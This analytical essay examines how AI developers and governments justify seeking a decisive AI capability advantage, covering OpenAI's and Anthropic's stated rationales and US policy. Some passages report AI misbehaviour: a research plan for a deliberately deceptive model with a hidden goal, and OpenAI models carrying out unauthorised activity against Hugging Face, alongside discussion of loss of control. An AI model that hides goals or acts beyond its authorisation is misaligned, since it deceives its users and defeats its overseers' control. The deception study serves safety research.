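# How AI Developers and States Justify Seeking a Decisive Capability Advantage

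## What a decisive capability advantage is and how it is justified

A decisive capability advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all its rivals together. No company or government has one today, but several American companies are trying to build systems that would outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). The idea that the first to succeed will have won everything has entered ordinary politics. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Companies and governments that want to be far ahead usually justify this by saying that humanity will be better off if they get there before somebody else does.

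### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on superintelligence in its analysis of racing because a state might gain more from spreading mere AGI through its economy than from building it first.

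Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments try to keep it from rivals through export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, at present mainly to China. Developers that are behind can use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a better one, to copy the better model's abilities cheaply.

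The standard name for this advantage is "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant superiority, in technology and otherwise, great enough for "complete world domination", a phrase that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow from him. The threshold is high and changes over time. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the EA Forum's online encyclopedia, a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. The entry adds that domination may require far more than the power to destroy, since the holder may also have to be safe from attack. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) describes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, for instance through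 a plan that kills hundreds of millions, but not necessarily enough to rule it.

Bostrom's definition concerns what the holder could do and leaves open what it would do. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if the holder has both the ability and a plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. On this view, an engineered disease that killed 99% of humanity might serve a terrorist group, but no democracy could use it. This view has some merit, but it makes a judgment about the holder's character part of the definition of its power. Bostrom's definition is safer because whether the holder would use its power well is one of the main things in dispute.

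The early Cold War shows why the two should be kept separate. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Pimpale recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. It isn't even clear that the monopoly was decisive. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, one participant thought the United States could have used the monopoly to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

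Later authors have adjusted the definition. Patell and Guest adopt a version that requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely, so a year or two of dominance would not count. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theory paper, treats the winner's advantage as a variable that runs from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. A variable advantage is probably more realistic, though most public argument assumes a value close to 1.

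### Other ways of being ahead

A capability lead is how far one developer's or country's AI systems are ahead of another's, in time or on some measure of capability, and it need not be decisive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists keeping the lead and converting it into a decisive advantage as separate tasks that an American government project would have to achieve. A project could succeed at one and fail at the other.

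Military superiority also falls short of a decisive advantage as long as the other side can threaten unbearable retaliation. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might well win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major American city to do so. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and deterrence, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the outcome of a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who has more weapons or a stronger economy than on who has more resolve.

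Market leadership is even further from a decisive capability advantage. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought governments were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing the world's resources unpunished. A company can have the best model and the most customers and still be subject to the courts and police of the country it operates in.

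Speakers usually switch between these meanings without saying so. The word "dominance" makes this easy, because US government documents use it for a lasting lead in AI technology, markets, standards and military use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet, calls for the country to "retain leadership" in one sentence and commits it to "dominance" in the next. In December of that year, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order, opened with the claim that leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains". The opening doesn't explain how leadership would produce dominance. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, is more careful about how AI bears on national power.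 It separates deterrence and the projection of force from the resources behind a state's power and from its ability to understand and adapt to events, and a country could gain in all of these areas and still be unable to dictate to others.

The confusion seriously weakens the argument. Sales figures and test scores can support a claim to leadership, but not the much stronger claim on which the urgency of "whoever wins" depends.

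### The argument in five premises

Stripped of its particulars, the usual justification for seeking a decisive advantage runs as follows.

1. The capability will be decisive.
2. Someone will get it.
3. A rival getting it would be much worse than our getting it.
4. We would use it well, and for others as well as ourselves.
5. Seeking it does not destroy the benefit.

Developers and states conclude that they should gain a decisive capability advantage first, and that doing so would serve more people than themselves. Any company or government can make the same argument.

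Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute four assumptions to advocates of racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security and prosperity depend on who has that advantage, and some other actor is racing or will be. These assumptions are meant to support an argument from national self-interest. Anyone who claims to act for humanity must also show that the world does much better if a particular contestant wins, which is considerably harder.

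**The capability will be decisive.** The argument's urgency depends on this premise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without a decisive prize, a race has no finishing line (there is no GDP race, for example), and the losers can catch up later or hold out together in the meantime. Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for a decisive advantage. Military capability must jump, because advantage is relative and rivals could match a gradual improvement as it came. The new capability must also defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) did much to spread the argument in Washington, makes a claim of about this strength. He expects an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues,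 describes a broad camp that rejects the premise and expects AI to take over much human work without allowing one state to prevail over all the others.

**Someone will get it.** This is a forecast about people as much as about technology. It is true only if the capability is feasible, a rival wants it, and our holding back would not change the rival's mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racer's view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back (only the order of the numbers matters). Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

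Now suppose that each side would be better off if both held back than if it raced alone, because even a lone racer risks war or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them. Racing then makes sense only for a side that expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the real situation. If they are right, the case for racing depends heavily on what the rival intends, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An American sprint, justified as a response to Chinese competition, might then cause China to race.

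**A rival getting it would be much worse.** Combined with the claim that someone will get it, this premise forms the replacement argument: if we do not build it, someone worse will, so it is better that we do. Speakers tend to describe only what the rival would do. The common fear, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report it, is that an authoritarian state would make its domination permanent, abolish free elections and spread its abuses abroad. That fear is serious, but the premise also requires an estimate of how the speaker's own side would behave with the same power, and the difference must be large enough to justify the risks of the race. If the conclusion is about what is better for humanity, the comparison must also consider humanity as a whole, not just the speaker's side.

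**We would use it well.** This justification depends on good intentions lasting after someone gains the power. Patell and Guest, who ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries, describe two obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that a promise that seems like a large sacrifice now may seem trivial beside the gains from breaking it later. The "type shift problem" is that new people take office, and the old ones may come to want different things once domination is possible. Patell and Guest write about a state, but a company's board and founders can change in the same ways.

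It is also unclear who "we" are. A group with a decisive advantage over foreigners would have one over its fellow citizens too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend, by concentrating power in a small group that no institution can check. Someone can therefore believe that a rival would be worse and still doubt that we would do well. Those beliefs favour our side over the rival's, but they do not show that anyone else should welcome our victory.

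**Seeking the advantage does not destroy its benefit.** Rendall and colleagues argue that it might, because the racer could be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of what it builds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* assigns a 15% risk of catastrophe to a government that races, and allows the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed anything that victory could bring. A rough calculation, simpler than the paper's own model, shows how much this matters. Count a pause as 0 and total victory as 1. A government that ran the 15% risk but was otherwise certain to win would break even if catastrophe were about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good (0.85 divided by 0.15). Anyone who counts human extinction among the possible catastrophes will put the ratio much higher. The 15% is an assumption, however, and advocates of racing reply that research on controlling advanced AI needs advanced AI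 to work on, so going slowly adds less safety than it seems to.

The first premise and the last are in tension, which is Katzke and Futerman's central objection. They argue that a system strong enough to overcome a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and that rivals who expected such a system would have reason to attack before it was ready. The more decisive the expected advantage, the harder it is to believe that anyone can seek it safely. If the expected advantage is smaller, seeking it is less alarming but also less necessary.

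### One sentence from Executive Order 14179

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing" (Federal Register, 2025). The same sentence gives two other purposes, national security and a more competitive economy. Later American AI policy builds on this order.

The sentence states a means and three ends. The phrase "in order to" asserts that American dominance promotes human flourishing, which is a compressed form of the fourth premise. The order does not explain how it does so or whether people outside the United States would share in it. The sentence refers to "human" rather than "American" flourishing, but the order's opening section promises a brighter future "for all Americans", and the other two ends are national. Competitiveness in particular comes at the expense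 of other countries. The sentence does not rank the ends, so it gives officials no guidance for when they conflict.

Readers have to supply the other premises themselves, because the sentence doesn't state them. Decisiveness is the least clear case. The order defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to an existing statute but doesn't define "dominance", which could mean selling most of the world's AI as well as military mastery. It would therefore be unfair to read the sentence as a plan for world domination, but the policy also can't be treated as urgent on the grounds that the advantage would be decisive. The words "sustain" and "global" hint at a contest, but the sentence mentions no rival and doesn't claim that someone else will get the capability or that this would be worse. It also doesn't account for any harm the pursuit might do. In the same order, Trump had officials review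 everything done under his predecessor's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI so that they could remove whatever stood in the way of dominance. A reader who accepts the policy must therefore assume that these removals would not do more harm than the lead would do good.

A policy statement need not defend every premise, and an unstated premise may be true. But changing only the country's name in the sentence can show how much the justification depends on its unstated premises. Many people who accept American dominance as a means to human flourishing would object to Chinese dominance as a means to the same end, and some would do the reverse. Their reactions depend on a belief about which country would use the power better, and that belief needs its own argument.

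### Sincerity, soundness and the right to act

People who dispute these justifications often treat three separate questions as one: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the argument is sound, and whether the speaker has the right to act on it.

A justification is sincere if the speaker believes it. Promises are weak evidence of sincerity, since someone who planned to abuse the advantage would make the same ones as someone who did not. Patell and Guest therefore look to costly signals, meaning acts that reveal something about an actor's aims because they require a sacrifice, but they doubt that even these would distinguish restrained actors from aggressive ones when there is so much to gain. Self-interest is likewise weak evidence of insincerity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has opposed certain rules on the use of copyrighted material on the ground that they would hurt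 the United States in its race with China. OpenAI would gain from having fewer such rules, which is a good reason to check the claim but does not show that it is false or that OpenAI disbelieves it.

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The speaker's sincerity affects neither condition, so showing that a speaker is a hypocrite does not refute any of the five premises.

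A sincere and sound justification does not give a developer or state the authority to act on it. A company that believed all five premises, and was right about them, would still be deciding how much risk of war or loss of control billions of people should bear, though none of them had appointed it to decide. According to Katzke and Futerman, a race makes this worse because it makes development hasty and secretive, which leaves the public no say. An elected government can claim authority from its own voters, but not from people in other countries, who would have to live under its advantage without ever having had a vote.

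## The argument that a responsible company must be at the frontier

Companies use the replacement argument against one another as well as against foreign states. Against one another, they argue that a careless or power-hungry rival could win, so a more responsible company should work at the frontier, among the builders of the most capable AI systems.

The strongest version of the argument holds that only those who build the best systems have influence, and that a responsible company can have it without winning. Safety researchers need advanced models to study, and the most advanced ones are held by the companies that train them. Legislators listen to people who know what the next model can do. Rivals feel pressure to match a safety practice adopted by a company competing for their customers, but they can ignore a charity that recommends it. The builder also decides who may use a system and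 for what. A careful organisation that stays out gives up all of this, and staying out doesn't make anything safer if the technology is coming anyway.

### What OpenAI's founders feared

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI email archives*, an online collection of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. A month later Altman proposed that they create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre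 Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

The founders worried most about DeepMind, the Google laboratory that Demis Hassabis leads. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk writing in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from an email that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, sent to Musk and Altman on September 20, 2017, during talks about adding a for-profit company. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, but their immediate concern was Musk, whose terms offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that control, but they feared he would keep it anyway once the company was making real progress. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and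 he left OpenAI's board the following February.

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* during its court fight with Musk, so the selection favours OpenAI. The exchange still shows that distrust of a rival gives no reason to trust one's own side. Within two years of founding OpenAI to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, its founders suspected one another of being unfit to control it.

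The emails also show how OpenAI's leaders came to believe that being careful required being ahead. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. Brockman replied with plans for custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. In the same message he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI should refuse to destroy the world in a close race. He also wanted it to set an example that would keep other developers honest. He evidently saw no conflict between these aims, though a laboratory that needs the best results every year would find it hard to refuse a close race.

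The founders' private emails are better evidence of sincerity than their public promises, because in them the founders were trying to persuade each other rather than the public. The emails also reveal mixed motives. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial return had driven their decisions during the negotiation. In an October 1, 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman favoured releasing a small open model partly because doing so "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted from the trial record in Willison, 2026). This reasoning is consistent with both a belief that fewer developers would make the world safer and a desire to protect OpenAI's business.

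### The Charter and its promise to assist

In 2018 OpenAI turned its founders' aims into a public Charter, which declared that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter also argued that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating policy and safety would not be enough.

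OpenAI limited this argument by committing to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise matters because it separates wanting a careful developer to build AGI first from wanting to be that developer. A company that only wanted a careful developer to be first would lose nothing it valued by stepping aside. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

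As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not repealed the Charter, which was still on its website on June 24, 2026. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had earlier cited the Charter's promise as a safeguard on OpenAI's own incentives. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but he does not promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, because Altman neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it. In practice, though, the new principles seem to have replaced it, since OpenAI's public policy agenda of June 2026 names them as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026).

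OpenAI does not appear ever to have invoked the promise. FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic already qualifies for OpenAI's help. Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI is unlikely to give it, because the company may not be able to tell which rivals are careful enough, which would make the promise of little use. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that an interviewer asked him, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in late 2026, whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He replied "I don't know" and added that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either.

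Critics have paid more attention to OpenAI's mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the word "safely" disappeared when the company restructured. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traced the cut to the 2024 version, which reduced several sentences to one about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The cut is weaker evidence that OpenAI's views changed than it seems. The 2018 Charter had already stated the mission in almost the same words and covered safety in the commitments that followed, and Altman's 2026 principles still include making safe systems. Leaving out the promise to assist is a bigger change, because OpenAI could have lost its position by keeping that promise.

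The 2026 principles give another reason for being at the frontier. Altman warns that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, and proposes to prevent this by putting general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that the principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions. Altman himself attributes the company's huge compute purchases to a belief in universal prosperity. Wide access does spread the benefits of AI, but it does not give customers control, because OpenAI would still decide what to train and on what terms to sell it.

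### Anthropic's bet and the race to the top

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explains that they were betting nobody could lead on safety through theory and papers without also building cutting-edge models.

Vox describes an experiment that illustrates why researchers would need a model capable of skilled deception to learn whether training can remove it. In 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was planning a version of the company's model Claude that would secretly aim to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing merely helpful. He wanted to find out whether standard training, in which developers reward the answers that human raters prefer, would remove the deception. His colleague Jared Kaplan suggested that crude deception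 might vanish simply because it was inefficient. Hubinger replied that such a result might only mean the researchers had not tried hard enough to produce a deceptive model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of that year's models (whether they do what people want) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. This supports the view that safety research needs advanced systems, but it also casts some doubt on the founding bet. If researchers could learn so little from the models of 2023, then Anthropic's early work at the frontier produced less safety knowledge than its founders hoped, while still adding to the competition.

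The plan depends on commercial success as well as research. Amodei describes a "middle way" between refusing to build AI, which would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it recklessly fast. Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and so lead companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". If a company adopts a costly precaution and keeps its customers, rivals can no longer claim that the precaution is unaffordable, and their customers and staff may start asking for it. Governments can later require it of every company, knowing that at least one has made it work. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's growing size will help him influence the direction of the industry.

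Anthropic used more aggressive language with investors. AIwire (2023) relays a TechCrunch report on a fundraising document in which the company predicted that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic may have meant only that newcomers would be shut out while the existing leaders kept pace with each other. But "anyone" suggests a broader claim, and a company raising money has reason to promise investors more than keeping pace with its rivals. On either reading, the prediction gives even the most careful company a reason to hurry, because one that fell behind by 2026 could not catch up.

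The prediction has not come true so far, at least in its broad sense. The best models of 2026 have not yet put one company too far ahead for others to catch up, though it is too early to judge the "subsequent cycles". According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, then regained the lead with a new model. He expected Anthropic to keep that lead at least until OpenAI's next releases.

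Anthropic's legal purpose has changed little. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and every later version to humanity's long-term benefit. In its October 2026 share prospectus, the company used the term "Company Purpose" 42 times and warned investors that it could not assure them of achieving it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reads the prospectus as suggesting that Anthropic is best placed to deal with catastrophic risks from AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* finds this position paradoxical because Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, although more powerful AI is also more likely to act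 dangerously.

### How other developers state their purposes

Google DeepMind's stated mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, closely resembles Anthropic's. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 letter that he wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence, whereas rivals, he said, wanted to direct the technology centrally. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. He and his partners said in their founding statement that safe superintelligence would be the company's only product, and that this would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure.

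OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all put humanity or "everyone" in their statements of purpose, so the statements are nearly useless for choosing among them. The companies differ in how they expect their presence at the frontier to help. OpenAI and Meta stress wide access, while Anthropic stresses the example it sets. Safe Superintelligence, unlike the other four, rejects the idea that a careful developer needs products and customers to have influence. People who left OpenAI started both Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic, but the two companies have made nearly opposite bets about how commerce affects safety.

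### Does another responsible company help?

Each of these ventures added a competitor. Altman and Musk wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted a safer company than OpenAI, and Musk then started xAI to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped found. Readers of *OpenAI email archives* objected that OpenAI had intensified a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competition. One added that people like Musk and Altman rarely consider joining someone else's project to improve it. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) similarly argues that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies.

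The companies can reply that there would have been a race even if they had stayed out. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that one Google research group had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, when OpenAI had 600. Google could have continued without OpenAI, perhaps more slowly, but with no outside laboratory to challenge its choices.

Whether a responsible newcomer reduces risk depends on how much its entry speeds up the race and whether its rivals copy its precautions, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose every existing developer would run a 20% risk of catastrophe if it reached AGI first, and the newcomer only 10%. If the newcomer has a one in four chance of being first, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But its entry also leaves everyone less time for safety work. If that raises every developer's risk by more than 2.5 percentage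 points, the newcomer has increased the overall risk. Now suppose the other developers copy its precautions and cut their own risk to 15%. The overall risk then falls to 13.75%, and entry remains worthwhile unless haste adds more than 6.25 points. In this example, the newcomer reduces risk more by influencing its rivals than by possibly reaching AGI first.

Every entrant can also claim to be more responsible than the others. If five companies each believe that they are the most responsible, at least four are wrong. The argument can still hold, since a company need only be safer than the developers it displaces or influences, and several companies could meet that condition. But a founder's confidence is weak evidence that their company meets it, because the founders of rival companies are just as confident and, by Altman's account, know little about one another's safety practices.

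The case for entry therefore rests largely on rivals copying a responsible company's safety practices, and the evidence that they do is suggestive. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind with another in May 2024. The order fits a race to the top, but governments and outside researchers were asking for such policies at the same time, so the later policies can't be attributed to Anthropic's example alone.

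A more recent case has the same weakness. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access like that of employees, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Later that year, according to TheWrap, OpenAI announced that it was bringing in teams from METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but it could have made the same decision out of fear of the courts and of further accidents. Its models had carried out unauthorised activity against the AI company Hugging Face in July, and its announcement came on the day that California's attorney general sued it over the incident.

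Embedded evaluators also weaken one part of the original argument. If outsiders can study the most advanced models from inside a company, safety researchers don't need to build their own. Anthropic could fairly answer that some company had to grant this access first, and that only a company with a frontier model could do so.

A race to the top is less able to slow companies down than to get them to adopt any single precaution. A company that must stay at the frontier to keep its influence can't go much slower than its least careful rival, and Anthropic has already loosened its pledge to pause. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Amodei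 had written in his September essay that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all".

Amodei's solution is for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which he concedes would need government support. Within days of his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. Rivals can freely copy one another's safety practices, but if they agree on a slower pace, they may have to defend the agreement in court.

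## The argument that democracies must hold the lead

Amodei, Altman and others argue that the United States and its allies should stay ahead, mainly because American companies that agreed to slow down would still have rivals in China that had made no such agreement. They are applying the replacement argument to countries, with authoritarian governments as the worse alternative. They also argue that a democratic lead would be better for everyone, including people who live under those governments.

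### The steps of the argument

Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse to obey. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that powerful AI could do these people's work and so remove this limit on tyranny. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control people on a scale that human agents could not manage alone.

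AI could also shift the military balance. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country with 100 million AI geniuses in a data centre. It could put 10 million to work on military strategy, another 10 million on making drones, and so on. He compares a country without such AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He doesn't explain why a three-year lead would be enough to produce so large an advantage.

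On this account, the leader would also set the rules, because the companies that build the best systems choose their safeguards, and countries that adopt the systems get those safeguards too. This step is weaker than the others, because Anthropic itself describes a future in which slightly worse but cheap Chinese models still win customers and influence in much of the world.

Finally, a wide lead would leave time for safety. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that if the two countries were nearly even, it would make sense for both to keep advancing the technology. A country well ahead could pause to test its systems without losing its lead. It would also have leverage, because a rival that could not win might prefer an agreement.

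However, a leader that takes time to be cautious shrinks its lead, which leaves it with less leverage in negotiations. The argument also assumes that the leader would choose caution, but a lead over China doesn't protect an American company from American rivals, and the closest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic are each other.

### Versions from 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most sweeping case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He wanted a comfortable lead partly so that the United States could give some of it up, for instance to work more on alignment at the most dangerous moment. He also thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to China. He expected the government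 to take over the work before the end of the decade, and so did not expect private companies to hold the decisive advantage for long.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" that gave other countries a larger part. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to what they needed. It would then use AI to gain military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too preferred taking the benefits to fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped that even a temporary advantage might become a durable one, and wrote of an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democratic moment at the end of the Cold War.

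The entente needs both the offer and the threat. A government that cared more about its own power than about medicines or growth could refuse the offer if there were no threat behind it, and the threat alone would be a plan for a group of friendly countries to dominate others.

Altman left less room for alternatives. In a July 2024 opinion article for the Washington Post, he wrote that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian states would control the future of AI, with "no third option". He suggested international institutions for AI, so he wasn't arguing against all cooperation. But his framing left out the outcomes that opponents of racing want, in which several powers have comparable AI and restrain one another, or all of them hold back.

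Companies soon used the argument to support particular requests and policy changes. In its March 2025 submission on the US government's AI action plan, OpenAI contrasted "democratic AI" with AI built under the Chinese Communist Party, and asked for relief from state laws and for the copyright rules it wanted. A month earlier, Google had dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security.

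Google's change follows from the argument. If AI will decide the military balance and democracies should have the advantage, their armed forces need AI suppliers. OpenAI's request is harder to justify this way, since a state safety law might slow American companies a little without changing who leads. The argument shows that a lead is valuable, but each measure meant to protect it still needs separate evidence that it adds to the lead and that its benefits outweigh its harms.

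### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made its most detailed case in May 2026, when it called for the United States and its allies to "lock in" a 12-to-24-month lead in the capability of their best models by 2028. It said the existing lead was "at least several months" but conceded that such estimates are uncertain.

Anthropic's confidence that the lead can grow rests on compute. It cites a projection, based on company plans, that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The projection compares two firms' production, while the study's estimate compares the compute available to each country's developers and assumes a policy that Anthropic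 was asking for.

Anthropic gives two explanations for why Chinese models are only months behind if compute matters so much. The first is that Chinese companies obtain American chips by smuggling them or by renting them in data centres abroad, since American export law covers the sale of chips and not their remote use. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The second is that Chinese laboratories use distillation, opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

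Anthropic's three requests follow from this diagnosis:

1. Close the loopholes on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment.
2. Punish distillation, make its illegality explicit, and help American developers detect it.
3. Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on it before cheaper Chinese systems reach them.

In the company's good scenario, governments have taken these steps. China does not match the American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, democracies write the rules, and the United States has more leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the bad scenario, governments have not acted. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

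Anthropic presents both scenarios as illustrations, but they pair good policy with a good outcome and bad policy with a bad one, and leave out cases that don't fit this pattern. The United States might secure a two-year lead and then lose control of its own systems, or use the lead to dictate to its allies. China might stay close behind and become more careful as its systems become more dangerous.

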